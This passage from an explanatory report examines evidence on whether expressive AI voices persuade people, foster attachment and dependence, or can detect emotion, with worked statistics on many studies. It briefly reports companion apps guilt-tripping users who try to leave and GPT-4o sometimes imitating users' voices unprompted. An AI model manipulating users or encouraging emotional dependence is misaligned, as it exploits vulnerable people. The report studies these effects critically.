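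There are two ways to express that change:

difference = 81.8 − 27.2 = 54.6 percentage points

relative rise = 54.6 ÷ 27.2 = 2.01, or 201%

Both are correct and mean that about three times as many people chose the false information. But the relative rise depends heavily on the starting figure, as the study's other results show.

| Voice and task | Neutral voice | Altered voice | Difference | Relative rise |
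|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, answering questions | 27.2% | 81.8% | 54.6 points | 201% |
| Authoritative, answering questions | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 points | 241% |
| Friendly, answering questions | 34.8% | 55.9% | 21.1 points | 61% |
| Authoritative and exaggerated, shopping | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 points | 2,028% |

The paper's abstract gives the 2,028% rise, which sounds ten times as impressive as 201%. In percentage points, it is only slightly larger.

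Such percentages are unreliable in small samples. The results section gives no counts, but 2.9% and 61.7% match one and 21 people out of 34. If three people had chosen the product in the neutral voice instead of one, the rise would have been 600%, less than a third as large. A shop therefore can't use this result to predict how much an authoritative voice would increase its sales.

The emotional voice's figures match six and 18 people out of 22 (or three and nine out of 11). The usual margin of error for a difference between two percentages is roughly:

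margin of error = 2 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. With 22 people for each voice, the margin is about 25 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 30 to 80 points. With 11 people for each voice, the margin would be about 36 points. These calculations assume that the two sets of answers came from different people. The voice very probably had an effect, but this study can't establish how large it was.

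The true effect is also more likely to be smaller than 54.6 points than larger. In a small experiment, chance inflates some results and shrinks others, and people usually quote the inflated ones. Zhang and colleagues found much smaller effects on their other measures. The emotional voice raised people's average rating of how likely they were to buy something from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale. It raised their average reported trust in a false claim from 4.97 to 5.20, while an urgent voice lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85.

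Nothing was at stake, either. Participants clicked on products they would never receive, and the researchers paid them the same 100 yuan whether they chose true information or false. Someone who doesn't care which of several claims is true may well go with the voice they like best. They would probably pay more attention to the content if a mistake cost them money, and the voice would then have less influence. When Van Zant and Berger gave listeners a real choice, a persuasive tone raised the share who took the recommendation by only five points. (Those listeners also had less room to move, since most of them took it anyway.)

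Zhang and colleagues also changed the wording slightly to suit each voice, so the words may explain some of the effect. Their most worrying finding, whatever the exact size of the effect, is that the voices influenced people who could recognise the emotional or authoritative tone. When asked afterwards, people identified a voice's tone correctly 76% of the time.

People resisted voices that sounded too urgent. Moderate urgency raised their interest in buying slightly, from 3.50 to 3.74, but exaggerated urgency reduced it to 3.24. One participant felt motivated at first but became resistant as the urgency grew too intense.

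### Product recommendations and sales calls

In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked people after each review how likely they were to buy the product, such as hand soap. The participants were apparently the same 335 people who had rated synthetic voices for trustworthiness. Each person heard only one type of voice, so nobody could compare a happy voice with a flat one.

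A happy voice was about as persuasive as a neutral one in favourable reviews. In unfavourable reviews, a neutral voice was better at putting people off than a sad or frustrated one. An assistant that sounds upset about a bad product may therefore warn people less effectively than one that calmly lists the product's faults.

Pias and colleagues conclude that tone affected people's buying intentions by making the voice more convincing. However, participants rated the voice after saying whether they would buy the products. Someone who had already decided to buy the soap might have called the voice convincing for that reason.

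Middle-aged female voices seemed about 0.4 standard deviations less persuasive than either middle-aged male voices or younger female voices. The effect of gender thus depended on age, much as it depended on the position the voice expressed in Busby and colleagues' phone calls.

The best evidence about real customers supports the same conclusion. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. No voice worked best for everyone. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone.

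Gentle and stern voices both did better than a coquettish one. The stern voice's success is evidence against the idea that a voice persuades mainly by being warm. Plain statements also worked better than questions.

Jia and colleagues compared voices with each other, so their experiments show which voice a company should choose but not how much it gains by using a voice at all. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether it was a weekday or a weekend. A company that makes thousands of calls a day could run such comparisons continuously and give each kind of customer the voice most likely to sell to them. Each adjustment might be worth a lot of money even if its effect were too small for a laboratory to detect.

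### Speech against text

Studies comparing voice and text agents that recommend products have had mixed results. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) suggests that one reason may be speech quality, particularly whether the voice stresses the right words.

People usually stress what is new to the listener. If a customer asks for a waterproof camera, a salesperson might say "this one is waterproof, and it's also very *light*", because the customer has already mentioned waterproofing. A synthesiser that takes no account of the conversation might stress "waterproof" instead, making the reply sound as if nobody had heard the request.

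In the experiment, 212 people talked to an agent that recommended a camera. Those who heard a voice that stressed words to suit what they already knew had a better opinion of the brand than those who read text. The voice seemed more humanlike and the recommendation more personal, and both impressions helped explain the difference.

This is one of the clearest results in favour of voice, but the advantage is over text. The agent would also have to do better than the ordinary synthetic voice that a third group heard to show that its well-placed stress was responsible. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more between the two voices. Well-placed stress also makes speech easier to follow, so supporters of expressive voices could fairly argue that it helps the customer.

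### Voices that resemble the listener's

Timbre is the quality that makes two voices sound different even when their pitch, loudness and tone are the same. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, has studied whether people are easier to persuade when a speaker's timbre resembles their own. The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 7,000 pitches on *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. The analysis found that entrepreneurs did better when they sounded like the investors.

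That result has other possible explanations. People who sound alike are often of the same sex and a similar age, and may come from the same region, so investors might have favoured people like themselves regardless of timbre. Hyun also ran four advertising experiments, which deal with this problem better, and found that people trusted voices similar to their own more.

Hyun's dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), contains an earlier version of the work that included AI voices imitating humans. Similarity to the listener's voice increased trust in these voices too, and people who trusted the voice more were more likely to accept its recommendation. The dissertation also analysed 2,791 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where speakers had no single listener to resemble. Campaigns raised more money when the speaker's voice was close to the average voice, but this mattered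 less when Kickstarter's staff had endorsed the project. People seem to rely more on the voice when they have little other information.

These findings matter for voice interfaces because an assistant receives a sample of the user's voice whenever the user speaks to it. Hyun's analysis needs less than ten seconds of audio, so a developer could have the assistant use whichever of its voices is closest to the user's. An assistant might also match the user's voice by accident. OpenAI found during testing that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, and added a filter that stops the conversation if the model departs from its approved voices.

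However, timbre is different from expressiveness. A completely flat voice can resemble the listener's, and a lively one can sound nothing like it.

### When a less trusted chatbot raises more money

A text experiment on charitable giving suggests that how much people trust a voice doesn't always predict how much it influences them. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people chatted for three minutes with a chatbot that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Some versions of the chatbot were optimistic and told success stories, while others were pessimistic, never mentioned hope and dwelt on loss and death. Afterwards, each person decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

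People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less (by 0.22 points), thought them less competent (by 0.37 points) and felt considerably worse after talking to them, but tended to give them more money.

Across all the participants, those who trusted the chatbot more gave more: €0.97 for each extra point of trust, and €0.92 for each extra point of perceived competence. If these figures described cause and effect, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised less:

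expected change = (−0.22 × €0.97) + (−0.37 × €0.92) = −€0.55

People who warmed to the chatbot tended to give more, but changing the chatbot did not have the effect that this correlation suggested. Perhaps people who care about wildlife are likely both to warm to a wildlife chatbot and to give generously, whatever its manner. A bleak message may also make the need seem more urgent while making the chatbot less appealing.

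The evidence that pessimism increased donations is weak. The difference was borderline statistically significant, pessimism explained only about 1% of the variation in donations, and the money was imaginary. The eight versions of the chatbot didn't differ significantly overall. A safer conclusion is that lower trust didn't reduce giving as the correlation would predict.

That is still a useful warning for research on voices. An expressive voice may influence people even when an experiment finds that it doesn't raise trust. For example, a trembling or desperate voice might raise money by upsetting people who don't particularly trust it. Conversely, a company could report high trust ratings for a voice that changes nobody's behaviour.

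### Why opinions and purchases may respond differently

Because a purchase is all or nothing, the same shift on an opinion scale can change purchases by different amounts. Suppose a voice makes everybody like a product more, by 0.2 standard deviations, and preferences follow a bell curve. If shoppers were evenly divided between the product and a rival, its share would rise from 50% to about 58%. If only 5% of shoppers had wanted it, its share would rise to about 7.4%.

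A voice can therefore have most influence on sales when people hardly care which product they get. Many everyday purchases are like this, and few people have firm views about hand soap. They are more likely to have firm views about immigration, and a pleasant voice gives them no reason to change those. (The relative rise would again mislead, since it is 16% in the first case and 48% in the second.)

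The effect of a temporary change in opinion also depends on when the person acts on it. If a conversation in June changes a voter's opinion but the change fades within a week, as in OpenAI's test, the conversation will have little effect on a November election. But a customer only needs to stay persuaded until they press "buy". Some who regret the purchase the next day will return the product, but many won't bother.

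People can also interpret the same tone differently in different settings. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a friendly voice raised people's interest in buying from 2.88 to 3.23 but lowered their trust in factual claims from 4.91 to 4.42. Some participants said that a friendly voice was too casual for serious information or reminded them of a sales pitch. They may expect a shop assistant to be enthusiastic but want a source of facts to be impartial.

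Text experiments confirm that opinions and actions don't always change together, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they had chatbots ask people to sign petitions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, a chatbot argued against a budget that experts had recommended. It was less persuasive, as measured by people's confidence in the experts, when it used a warm manner with greetings, praise and emojis, or when it tailored its explanations to people's jobs or hobbies, but not when it did both. Neither approach, alone or combined, detectably changed how many people rejected the budget.

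Shoppers are not necessarily easier to influence than voters. They spend their own money, and they can usually read reviews and compare prices. Most of the shopping experiments left out these safeguards, just as experiments on political opinion leave out everything else that people hear during a campaign. The effect of a voice on sales may shrink outside the laboratory, as political persuasion did in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

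### What a decisive trial would hold constant

A decisive trial would measure both opinions and choices in the same people. Each participant could talk to an assistant about a policy and then about two kettles, and take home whichever kettle they chose. One group would hear an expressive voice and another a flat one. A third would read the replies as they appeared on screen at the speed of speech, so that text didn't deliver more arguments in the same time.

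The assistant would draw on the same prewritten points in every conversation, as the chatbot in *Personalized to Persuade* did. Both voices would have the same timbre, accent, and apparent age and gender, because results from Hyun and from Busby and colleagues suggest that such features can affect persuasion by themselves. The voices would also have the same average speed and loudness. The researchers couldn't fully match pitch and timing, because variation in these is largely what makes a voice expressive.

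A useful experiment would need to use a current AI voice. *When Artificial Intelligence Voices Human Concerns*, an experiment on messages about climate change, used an obviously mechanical voice from a news app. Its results are weak evidence about voices that can laugh and hesitate.

For half of the participants, the assistant should recommend the worse kettle, perhaps one that costs more and has a shorter guarantee. A voice that only helps people choose between two equally good kettles does little harm, but one that also leads people to buy the worse kettle costs them money.

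For a yes-or-no choice, the rule of thumb for sample size becomes:

people per group = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ (difference)²

Here p is the average share of people who follow the recommendation. Each group would need about 1,080 people to detect the five-point rise that Van Zant and Berger's human speakers achieved, from 76% to 81%. That is thirty times as many as took part in the Mandarin study. Testing whether the voice helped the worse kettle as much as the better one would require roughly four times as many again.

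A week later, the researchers would ask people again for their opinions on the policy and offer to exchange their kettle for the other one for free. If more of those who had heard the expressive voice wanted to exchange it than of the others, the voice had probably led them to choose a kettle they didn't want.

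## What weeks of use do to attachment and dependence

People may talk to the same assistant every day. Someone who first asked it about ibuprofen might return to describe a bad day at work, and after a month might feel lost without it. OpenAI warned in 2024 that users might come to need less human company.

Attachment to an assistant means feeling close to it, while emotional dependence means needing it for comfort or reassurance. People can have either without the other. Both take time to develop, so a single laboratory session can't show whether an expressive voice encourages them.

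### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The main evidence is the MIT and OpenAI trial in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 American adults to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers also randomised the topic. Some people discussed personal matters, such as what they were most grateful for. Others discussed impersonal questions, such as whether remote work makes companies less productive, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine combinations, with roughly 109 people in each.

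Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness
- socialising with real people
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use of the chatbot

People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 11% longer than with the neutral voice (5.56 minutes) and 42% longer than with the text version (4.35 minutes). That doesn't prove they enjoyed it more, because listening to a reply takes longer than skimming it.

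The trial's engaging and neutral versions used the same pair of ChatGPT voices, Ember and Sol, but differed in both wording and tone, so any difference in outcomes could come from the wording rather than the tone. And because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, if the whole group had become lonelier over the month, nobody could have told whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

### A benefit that disappeared

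The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that, after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, likewise linked voice to better well-being with brief use and to worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. The engaging voice did no worse than the neutral voice or text.

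The summary also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use, and reported that impersonal ones tended to increase dependence. This is surprising, since discussing feelings seems more likely to create attachment than discussing remote work.

The October 2025 revision of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that neither the assigned voice nor the assigned topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

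The two versions of the paper draw different conclusions from the same 981 people. The researchers no longer report that talking to ChatGPT relieves loneliness, so citations of the trial as evidence for that claim are out of date.

### Why adjusting for time can mislead

Adjusting for time means comparing voice users with text users who spent just as long with the chatbot. But the voice itself affects how long people stay, so the two groups can contain different kinds of people.

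Suppose a text group and a voice group each have 100 people, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. In each group, 40 people will have a bad month and end it with a loneliness score of 8 out of 10, while the other 60 will have a good month and end it with a score of 4. Those having a good month use the chatbot only briefly. Among those having a bad month, half of the text users find typing tedious and quickly give up, but all of the voice users keep talking.

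| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Brief users | 80 people, average loneliness 5 | 60 people, average loneliness 4 |
| Long users | 20 people, average loneliness 8 | 40 people, average loneliness 8 |
| Everyone | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Voice seems to reduce loneliness by one point among brief users but not at all among long users. The March paper reported the same pattern. Here it appears because the voice moved 20 unhappy people out of the "brief" row, even though it has no effect on loneliness.

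The example shows why the March result was weak evidence, though it doesn't prove that this happened in the trial. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start is safe, because a voice they hadn't heard yet can't have affected their loneliness at that point. But that adjustment wouldn't solve the problem in the example, because nobody knew at the start whose month would go badly.

Adjusting for time spent talking can also hide harm. If an engaging voice kept people talking so long that they stopped seeing their friends, the voice would have harmed them through the extra time. Comparing them with text users who talked just as long would remove that harm from the result.

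Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, give the general rule. Adjusting for something that happens after random assignment, such as how interesting people found a conversation, destroys the comparability that randomisation created. The safer calculation ignores how much anybody used the chatbot:

effect of being given a voice = average outcome of everyone given a voice − average outcome of everyone given text

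Hamada and Gu cite the trial's revised finding that using voice rather than text had no significant effect on loneliness or socialising.

### Who was left at the end

That calculation works only if researchers can measure everyone they assigned. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that 2,539 people enrolled in the trial, but the analysis covers only 981 of them (39%). The exclusions included 644 people who missed daily tasks, 535 who missed the first or last survey and 101 who used the chatbot too little.

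Excluding people for low use is risky for the same reason as adjusting for use. If a dull voice drives away people who are already busy with friends, the people left in the dull-voice group will be lonelier on average. The researchers also excluded 29 people who had a voice version but typed instead, a rule that could only remove people from the voice groups.

The groups that remained in Shi and colleagues' study may have differed. At the start, 31.6% of participants assigned personal topics would have chosen a chatbot for talking about personal issues, compared with 20.2% of those assigned impersonal topics. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred trials. Perhaps different people dropped out of each group, or some already knew their topic when they answered. This gap is between topic groups, but the same exclusions also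 affected the comparison between voices.

Shi and colleagues, who did adjust for these starting preferences, found that the share of people who would choose a chatbot rose by 11.6 percentage points after a month of personal conversations and 9.5 points after a month of open-ended ones, but fell by 1.2 points after a month of impersonal ones. In the personal group, the share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 points. People could select both, so some were adding the chatbot while still choosing a human.

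This is compatible with the revised paper, which found no effect of topic, because the outcomes differ. Someone can become more willing to discuss a problem with ChatGPT without becoming lonelier or dependent on it, though dependence may still begin with that willingness. In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes typing to an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Both groups typed, so the greater preference for AI arose without a voice interface.

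### What the null result leaves open

The trial found no significant effect of voice, but with about 327 people for each version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. That makes a large effect on the average user unlikely, though the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

An effect limited to a few people would be even harder to detect. Suppose an engaging voice raised dependence by a full standard deviation in 3% of users and did not affect the rest. The average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations, and a trial would need nearly 18,000 people per group to detect it. About ten people in this trial would have been affected.

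Four weeks may also be too short. About 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Its novelty might have made the voice seem more appealing than it would later, or they might have needed more than a month to become attached.

### People who choose to talk more

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes, which has attracted more attention than the null result, is only a correlation, because the researchers set a minimum of five minutes a day and let people choose how much more to use the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also have more reason to talk to a chatbot, and somebody who has just moved to a new city may be both lonelier and more likely to use one. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily causes harm.

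People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were more dependent on it. Trust may lead to dependence, but people who come to depend on something also have a motive to trust it, so the direction of cause is unclear.

The trial does contain a small, unintended test of whether extra time is harmful. People randomly assigned the engaging voice used it for nearly two minutes a day longer, on average, than those assigned text, and their outcomes weren't detectably worse. That counts slightly against the idea that every minute does serious damage, but two minutes is very little, and a benefit of the voice could have offset a harm from the time. A better test would randomly limit some people to ten minutes a day and let others talk for as long as they liked.

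Following people for longer helps to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and such use predicted later loneliness. If both links are causal, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other. But a slow change such as a failing marriage could cause both, and the study wasn't about voice.

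Other surveys find a similar association. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed answers from 1,131 users of companion chatbots and 4,363 chat sessions donated by 244 of them. People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. Those who did so had lower well-being, particularly if they used the chatbot intensively, disclosed a lot and had little support from other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being, through less contact with people. Having few friends may both lower someone's well-being and lead them to use a chatbot.

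### A few heavy users

OpenAI and MIT also studied ordinary ChatGPT use, in which nobody was assigned a version. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to examine more than three million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or using pet names. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations.

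For three months, Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, then the speech-to-speech version of ChatGPT, and compared them with a random sample of voice users. A heavy user was anyone who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day.

Most conversations were neutral or practical. Even among the heavy users, only a small group often had emotional conversations. People in that group were more inclined to see ChatGPT as a friend, according to the summary by OpenAI and MIT. Even so, if only 1% of the 150 million people who now speak to ChatGPT each week often had emotional conversations with it, that would be 1.5 million people.

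In a survey with 4,076 replies, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of each group saw it as a friend. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some of the people who talked to ChatGPT most.

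The trial gives the clearest reason not to treat these patterns as effects of voice. In a separate sample of 398,707 real conversations, most signs of emotional involvement were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, the text conversations contained more emotional signs per message. The measures aren't identical, and a long conversation gives the software more chances to detect a sign. But the most likely explanation is that people choose voice when they want to chat and text when they want help with a task.

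Expressiveness doesn't explain the gap well either. The emotional signs were slightly more common with ChatGPT's older, chained voice mode than with the more expressive Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest this was because people hadn't yet got used to the newer mode. The software analysed transcripts, so it would have missed affection that users expressed only in their tone.

### Companion chatbots and word games

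In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot by text every day for 21 days or to play word games. The trial didn't use voice, but unlike the ChatGPT trial, it had a group that didn't use a chatbot, which makes it a better comparison for some purposes.

The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.42 standard deviations or more. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot at a follow-up four weeks later. So returning to an app every day isn't in itself a sign of emotional dependence.

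People who attributed more human traits to the chatbot reported larger effects on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a desire for social connection leads people to see the chatbot as more human, which then increases its social effects. If so, a humanlike voice might strengthen those effects. However, they didn't randomise how human the chatbot seemed, and people may describe a chatbot as more human because they feel it has changed their lives.

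Some companies also give users reasons to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement. A hurt tone of voice might make the same words harder to ignore, but an app can evidently discourage people from leaving without one. (Some jurisdictions now have laws on companion chatbots.)

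Attachment may be easiest to see when a company takes something away. Hamada and Gu describe research, covering 54,861 posts and 1,452 survey participants, on what happened when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play and when OpenAI introduced GPT-5. After both changes, more people reacted negatively, described the change as a loss and demanded the old version back. Because the companies chose the timing, these reactions are better evidence of attachment than a questionnaire asking people how attached they feel. They don't show how common attachment is, since people unaffected by a change seldom post about it.

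### Emotional reliance in newer voice models

OpenAI now tests its models for what it calls emotional reliance. The test, described in its *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*, checks whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI published scores, where 1 is perfect, for GPT-Live and the Advanced Voice Mode models it replaced.

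| Source of the prompts | Old voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Old small model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' conversations | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic speech | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The new models did much better on the synthetic prompts but no better on the real ones. The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 wasn't statistically significant. But OpenAI had built the real-user test around cases that the old models handled badly, which should have made it easy for a new model to improve. GPT-Live-1 improved greatly on self-harm and illicit behaviour. Emotional reliance was the only one of six categories in which its score fell, and both new models scored lowest there.

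OpenAI says the two tests differ because real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. That fits with how people form attachments. A model can easily refuse a new user's request to be their only friend, but it is harder to detect when friendly chats about lonely evenings have become a habit.

These scores help find bad replies, but they don't measure dependence. A model could follow every rule and still leave someone feeling that nobody else listens to them so well. OpenAI also chose difficult cases, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18% of ordinary emotional conversations go wrong.

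Fang and colleagues tested an older voice model, GPT-4o, which waited for its turn to speak. The newer GPT-Live can murmur "mhmm" while someone describes their day. If such small signs of attention make people feel close to a listener, the trial's null result may not hold for the voices people use now.

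## Can a system tell from a voice what the speaker feels?

Someone who asks about ibuprofen in a shaky voice may be frightened, cold, out of breath or getting over flu, or their voice may always shake. A friend could probably tell which, because they know how the person normally sounds and what has happened that day. Software that receives a few seconds of sound has much less information to judge from.

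Speech emotion recognition software scores above 90% in some tests. These scores measure how often the software's label for a recording matches the one people gave it, which usually describes how an actor was trying to sound or how a speaker sounded to strangers. Few researchers have compared the software's labels with what speakers felt.

### From a recording to a label

Developers start with recordings and need an emotion label for each one. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used Emozionalmente, an Italian collection of 6,902 clips in which 431 people acted six emotions and a neutral tone. Five listeners judged the emotion in each clip.

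The software then has to turn each clip into numbers. Researchers used to choose the measurements themselves. According to *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024), the psychologists Rainer Banse and Klaus Scherer used 29 measurements of pitch, timing, loudness and voice quality in 1996, and one standard set now has 88. Most recent systems start from a large speech model such as WavLM, which has learnt general patterns of sound by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. The models that Giordano and colleagues used produce 1,024 numbers for each short stretch of a clip. Nobody chose what these numbers stand for, so it is hard to know whether a system depends on a tremble in the voice, the words or the sound of the microphone.

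The last step is simpler. One version averages the numbers over the whole clip and feeds the result to a small network, which scores each of the seven labels. Training adjusts the network so that the label people gave the clip tends to score highest. Other systems estimate arousal, valence and dominance instead of choosing a label, and learn from listeners' ratings on those scales.

### Intended, perceived and felt emotion

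Suppose a director asks an actor to sound afraid, a listener thinks the actor sounds sad, and the actor, on the fortieth take, mostly feels bored. The recording could correctly be labelled "fear" for the emotion the actor was asked to portray, "sadness" for the emotion the listener perceived, or "boredom" for the emotion the actor felt.

Individual listeners in the Italian study identified the speaker's intended emotion 66.4% of the time. That is fairly typical, since O'Shaughnessy puts listeners' accuracy at 60–70% when they choose among five common emotions. The five listeners' most common choice matched the intended emotion for 79.1% of clips. Fear was the hardest to recognise, at 67%, and listeners often confused it with sadness. All five listeners agreed on only about a quarter of the clips, but when they did, they always chose the intended emotion.

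The choice of label also affects the software's measured accuracy. Averaged across emotions, the best system that Giordano and colleagues trained on intended emotions identified 82.5% of them, while the best one trained on listeners' most popular votes identified 74.6%. That doesn't make the second system worse, because its task was different. When votes were tied, the researchers used whichever label came first in their list. The second system matched the label for 92.3% of the unanimous clips but only 48.4% of the tied ones, where another answer was just as popular.

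Nearly all the data available to developers has one of these two kinds of label. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compiles 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. Of the 28 collections of acted speech, 26 are labelled with what the speaker was trying to express. All seven collections of more natural speech are labelled with what listeners perceived, and the catalogue has no category for what the speaker felt.

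### Does each emotion have its own sound?

Software trained on these labels could still detect felt emotion if each emotion had a reliable outward sign. Psychologists disagree about whether such signs exist, and they have argued mostly about faces.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed research on facial movements and six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But angry people also do many other things with their faces, so scowling isn't a reliable sign of anger. It isn't specific to anger either, because people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. And researchers haven't studied enough cultures and situations to know how far their findings generalise. (The European Union's AI Act mentions the same three shortcomings.)

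A voice might be more revealing than a face, so this review's findings may not apply to voice interfaces. But the same problems could easily arise. Some people go quiet when they are furious. A raised voice may signal anger, delight or a bad phone line, and what counts as shouting in one family may be normal conversation in another.

Research hasn't found a clear vocal sound for each emotion. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues reviewed work published since Banse and Scherer's 1996 study and were surprised that the findings disagreed too much to give a definitive description of how specific emotions sound. One possible reason is that acted speech differs acoustically from spontaneous speech, and actors may rely on stereotypes. Researchers also often discard clips whose emotion listeners fail to recognise. The remaining clips sound more alike than real expressions do, which may make emotions look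 easier to identify than they are.

The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner think much of this research has been too narrow, because people express far more than six emotions and tests limited to those six miss much of the information in an expression. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues agree that researchers should study more emotions. They give the example of pitch, which tends to be higher for joy and amusement but lower for lust and admiration. A researcher who labelled all four "happiness" might average out the difference and conclude that pitch reveals little.

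In 2019 Cowen and colleagues analysed 2,519 speech samples from 100 actors in five cultures and identified acoustic features that tracked 12 dimensions or categories of emotion. (Cowen later founded Hume AI, whose software Efthymiou and colleagues used in their bank experiment.)

Barrett (2022) rejects the assumption that each emotion has its own diagnostic signals. *Context Reconsidered* attributes this assumption to Cowen and Keltner, among others. Barrett argues that experiments create much of the apparent agreement about what expressions mean by making people choose from a short list. Someone who sees a scowl can answer "anger" or "disgust" but not "confusion" or "gastric discomfort". When researchers take the list away, people's answers vary enormously. Emotion software has the same limitation, because a system with seven labels must choose one of them even when a sore throat has changed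 the caller's voice.

Barrett also thinks that much of an expression's meaning comes from context. A photograph of Serena Williams celebrating a victory at the US Open seems, without context, to show a woman screaming in terror. A recording of her shout alone might be just as misleading.

The two sides partly agree. Barrett and colleagues quote Keltner and a co-author as saying that neither facial movements nor vocal cues have a "one-to-one correspondence" with experiences of emotion. The two sides disagree about how much expressions vary and why.

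Cowen's study is better evidence that software can detect how people sound than that it can detect how they feel, because the speakers were actors and the analysis compared the sound of their voices with judgements of emotion. A system with 12 labels may describe a sigh better than one with six, but neither can establish that the person who sighed was sad.

### Accuracy on acted and natural speech

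Systems that infer emotion from speech score highest on small collections of acted recordings. One of the most popular, EMO-DB, has 535 recordings of ten actors reading the same ten German sentences. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports that a system built on WavLM labelled the emotion correctly in 92.67% of EMO-DB test recordings. But because all the actors read the same sentences, every test sentence also appeared in the training recordings. Scores are typically 10–20 percentage points lower when the sentences are new.

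Emotions are much harder to recognise in natural speech. In 2025, 93 research teams entered a competition to recognise emotions in podcasts (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*). The winning system for emotion labels combined 14 models and used transcripts as well as sound. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) report in *MEDUSA* that it chose the right label 43.2% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight labels.

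The competition's test left out some of the hardest speech because it excluded clips whose label listeners could not agree on. Such clips made up 19% of the training set. But the 43.2% figure may also understate what the system can do. Each correct label combined the judgements of at least five listeners, and any one of them would presumably have disagreed with it some of the time.

Some emotions are also much more common in podcasts than others. About 35% of the training clips were neutral and only 1% were fearful. With data like this, plain accuracy can be misleading. If 90 out of 100 clips are neutral and 10 are angry, software that labels every clip neutral is 90% accurate but never detects anger.

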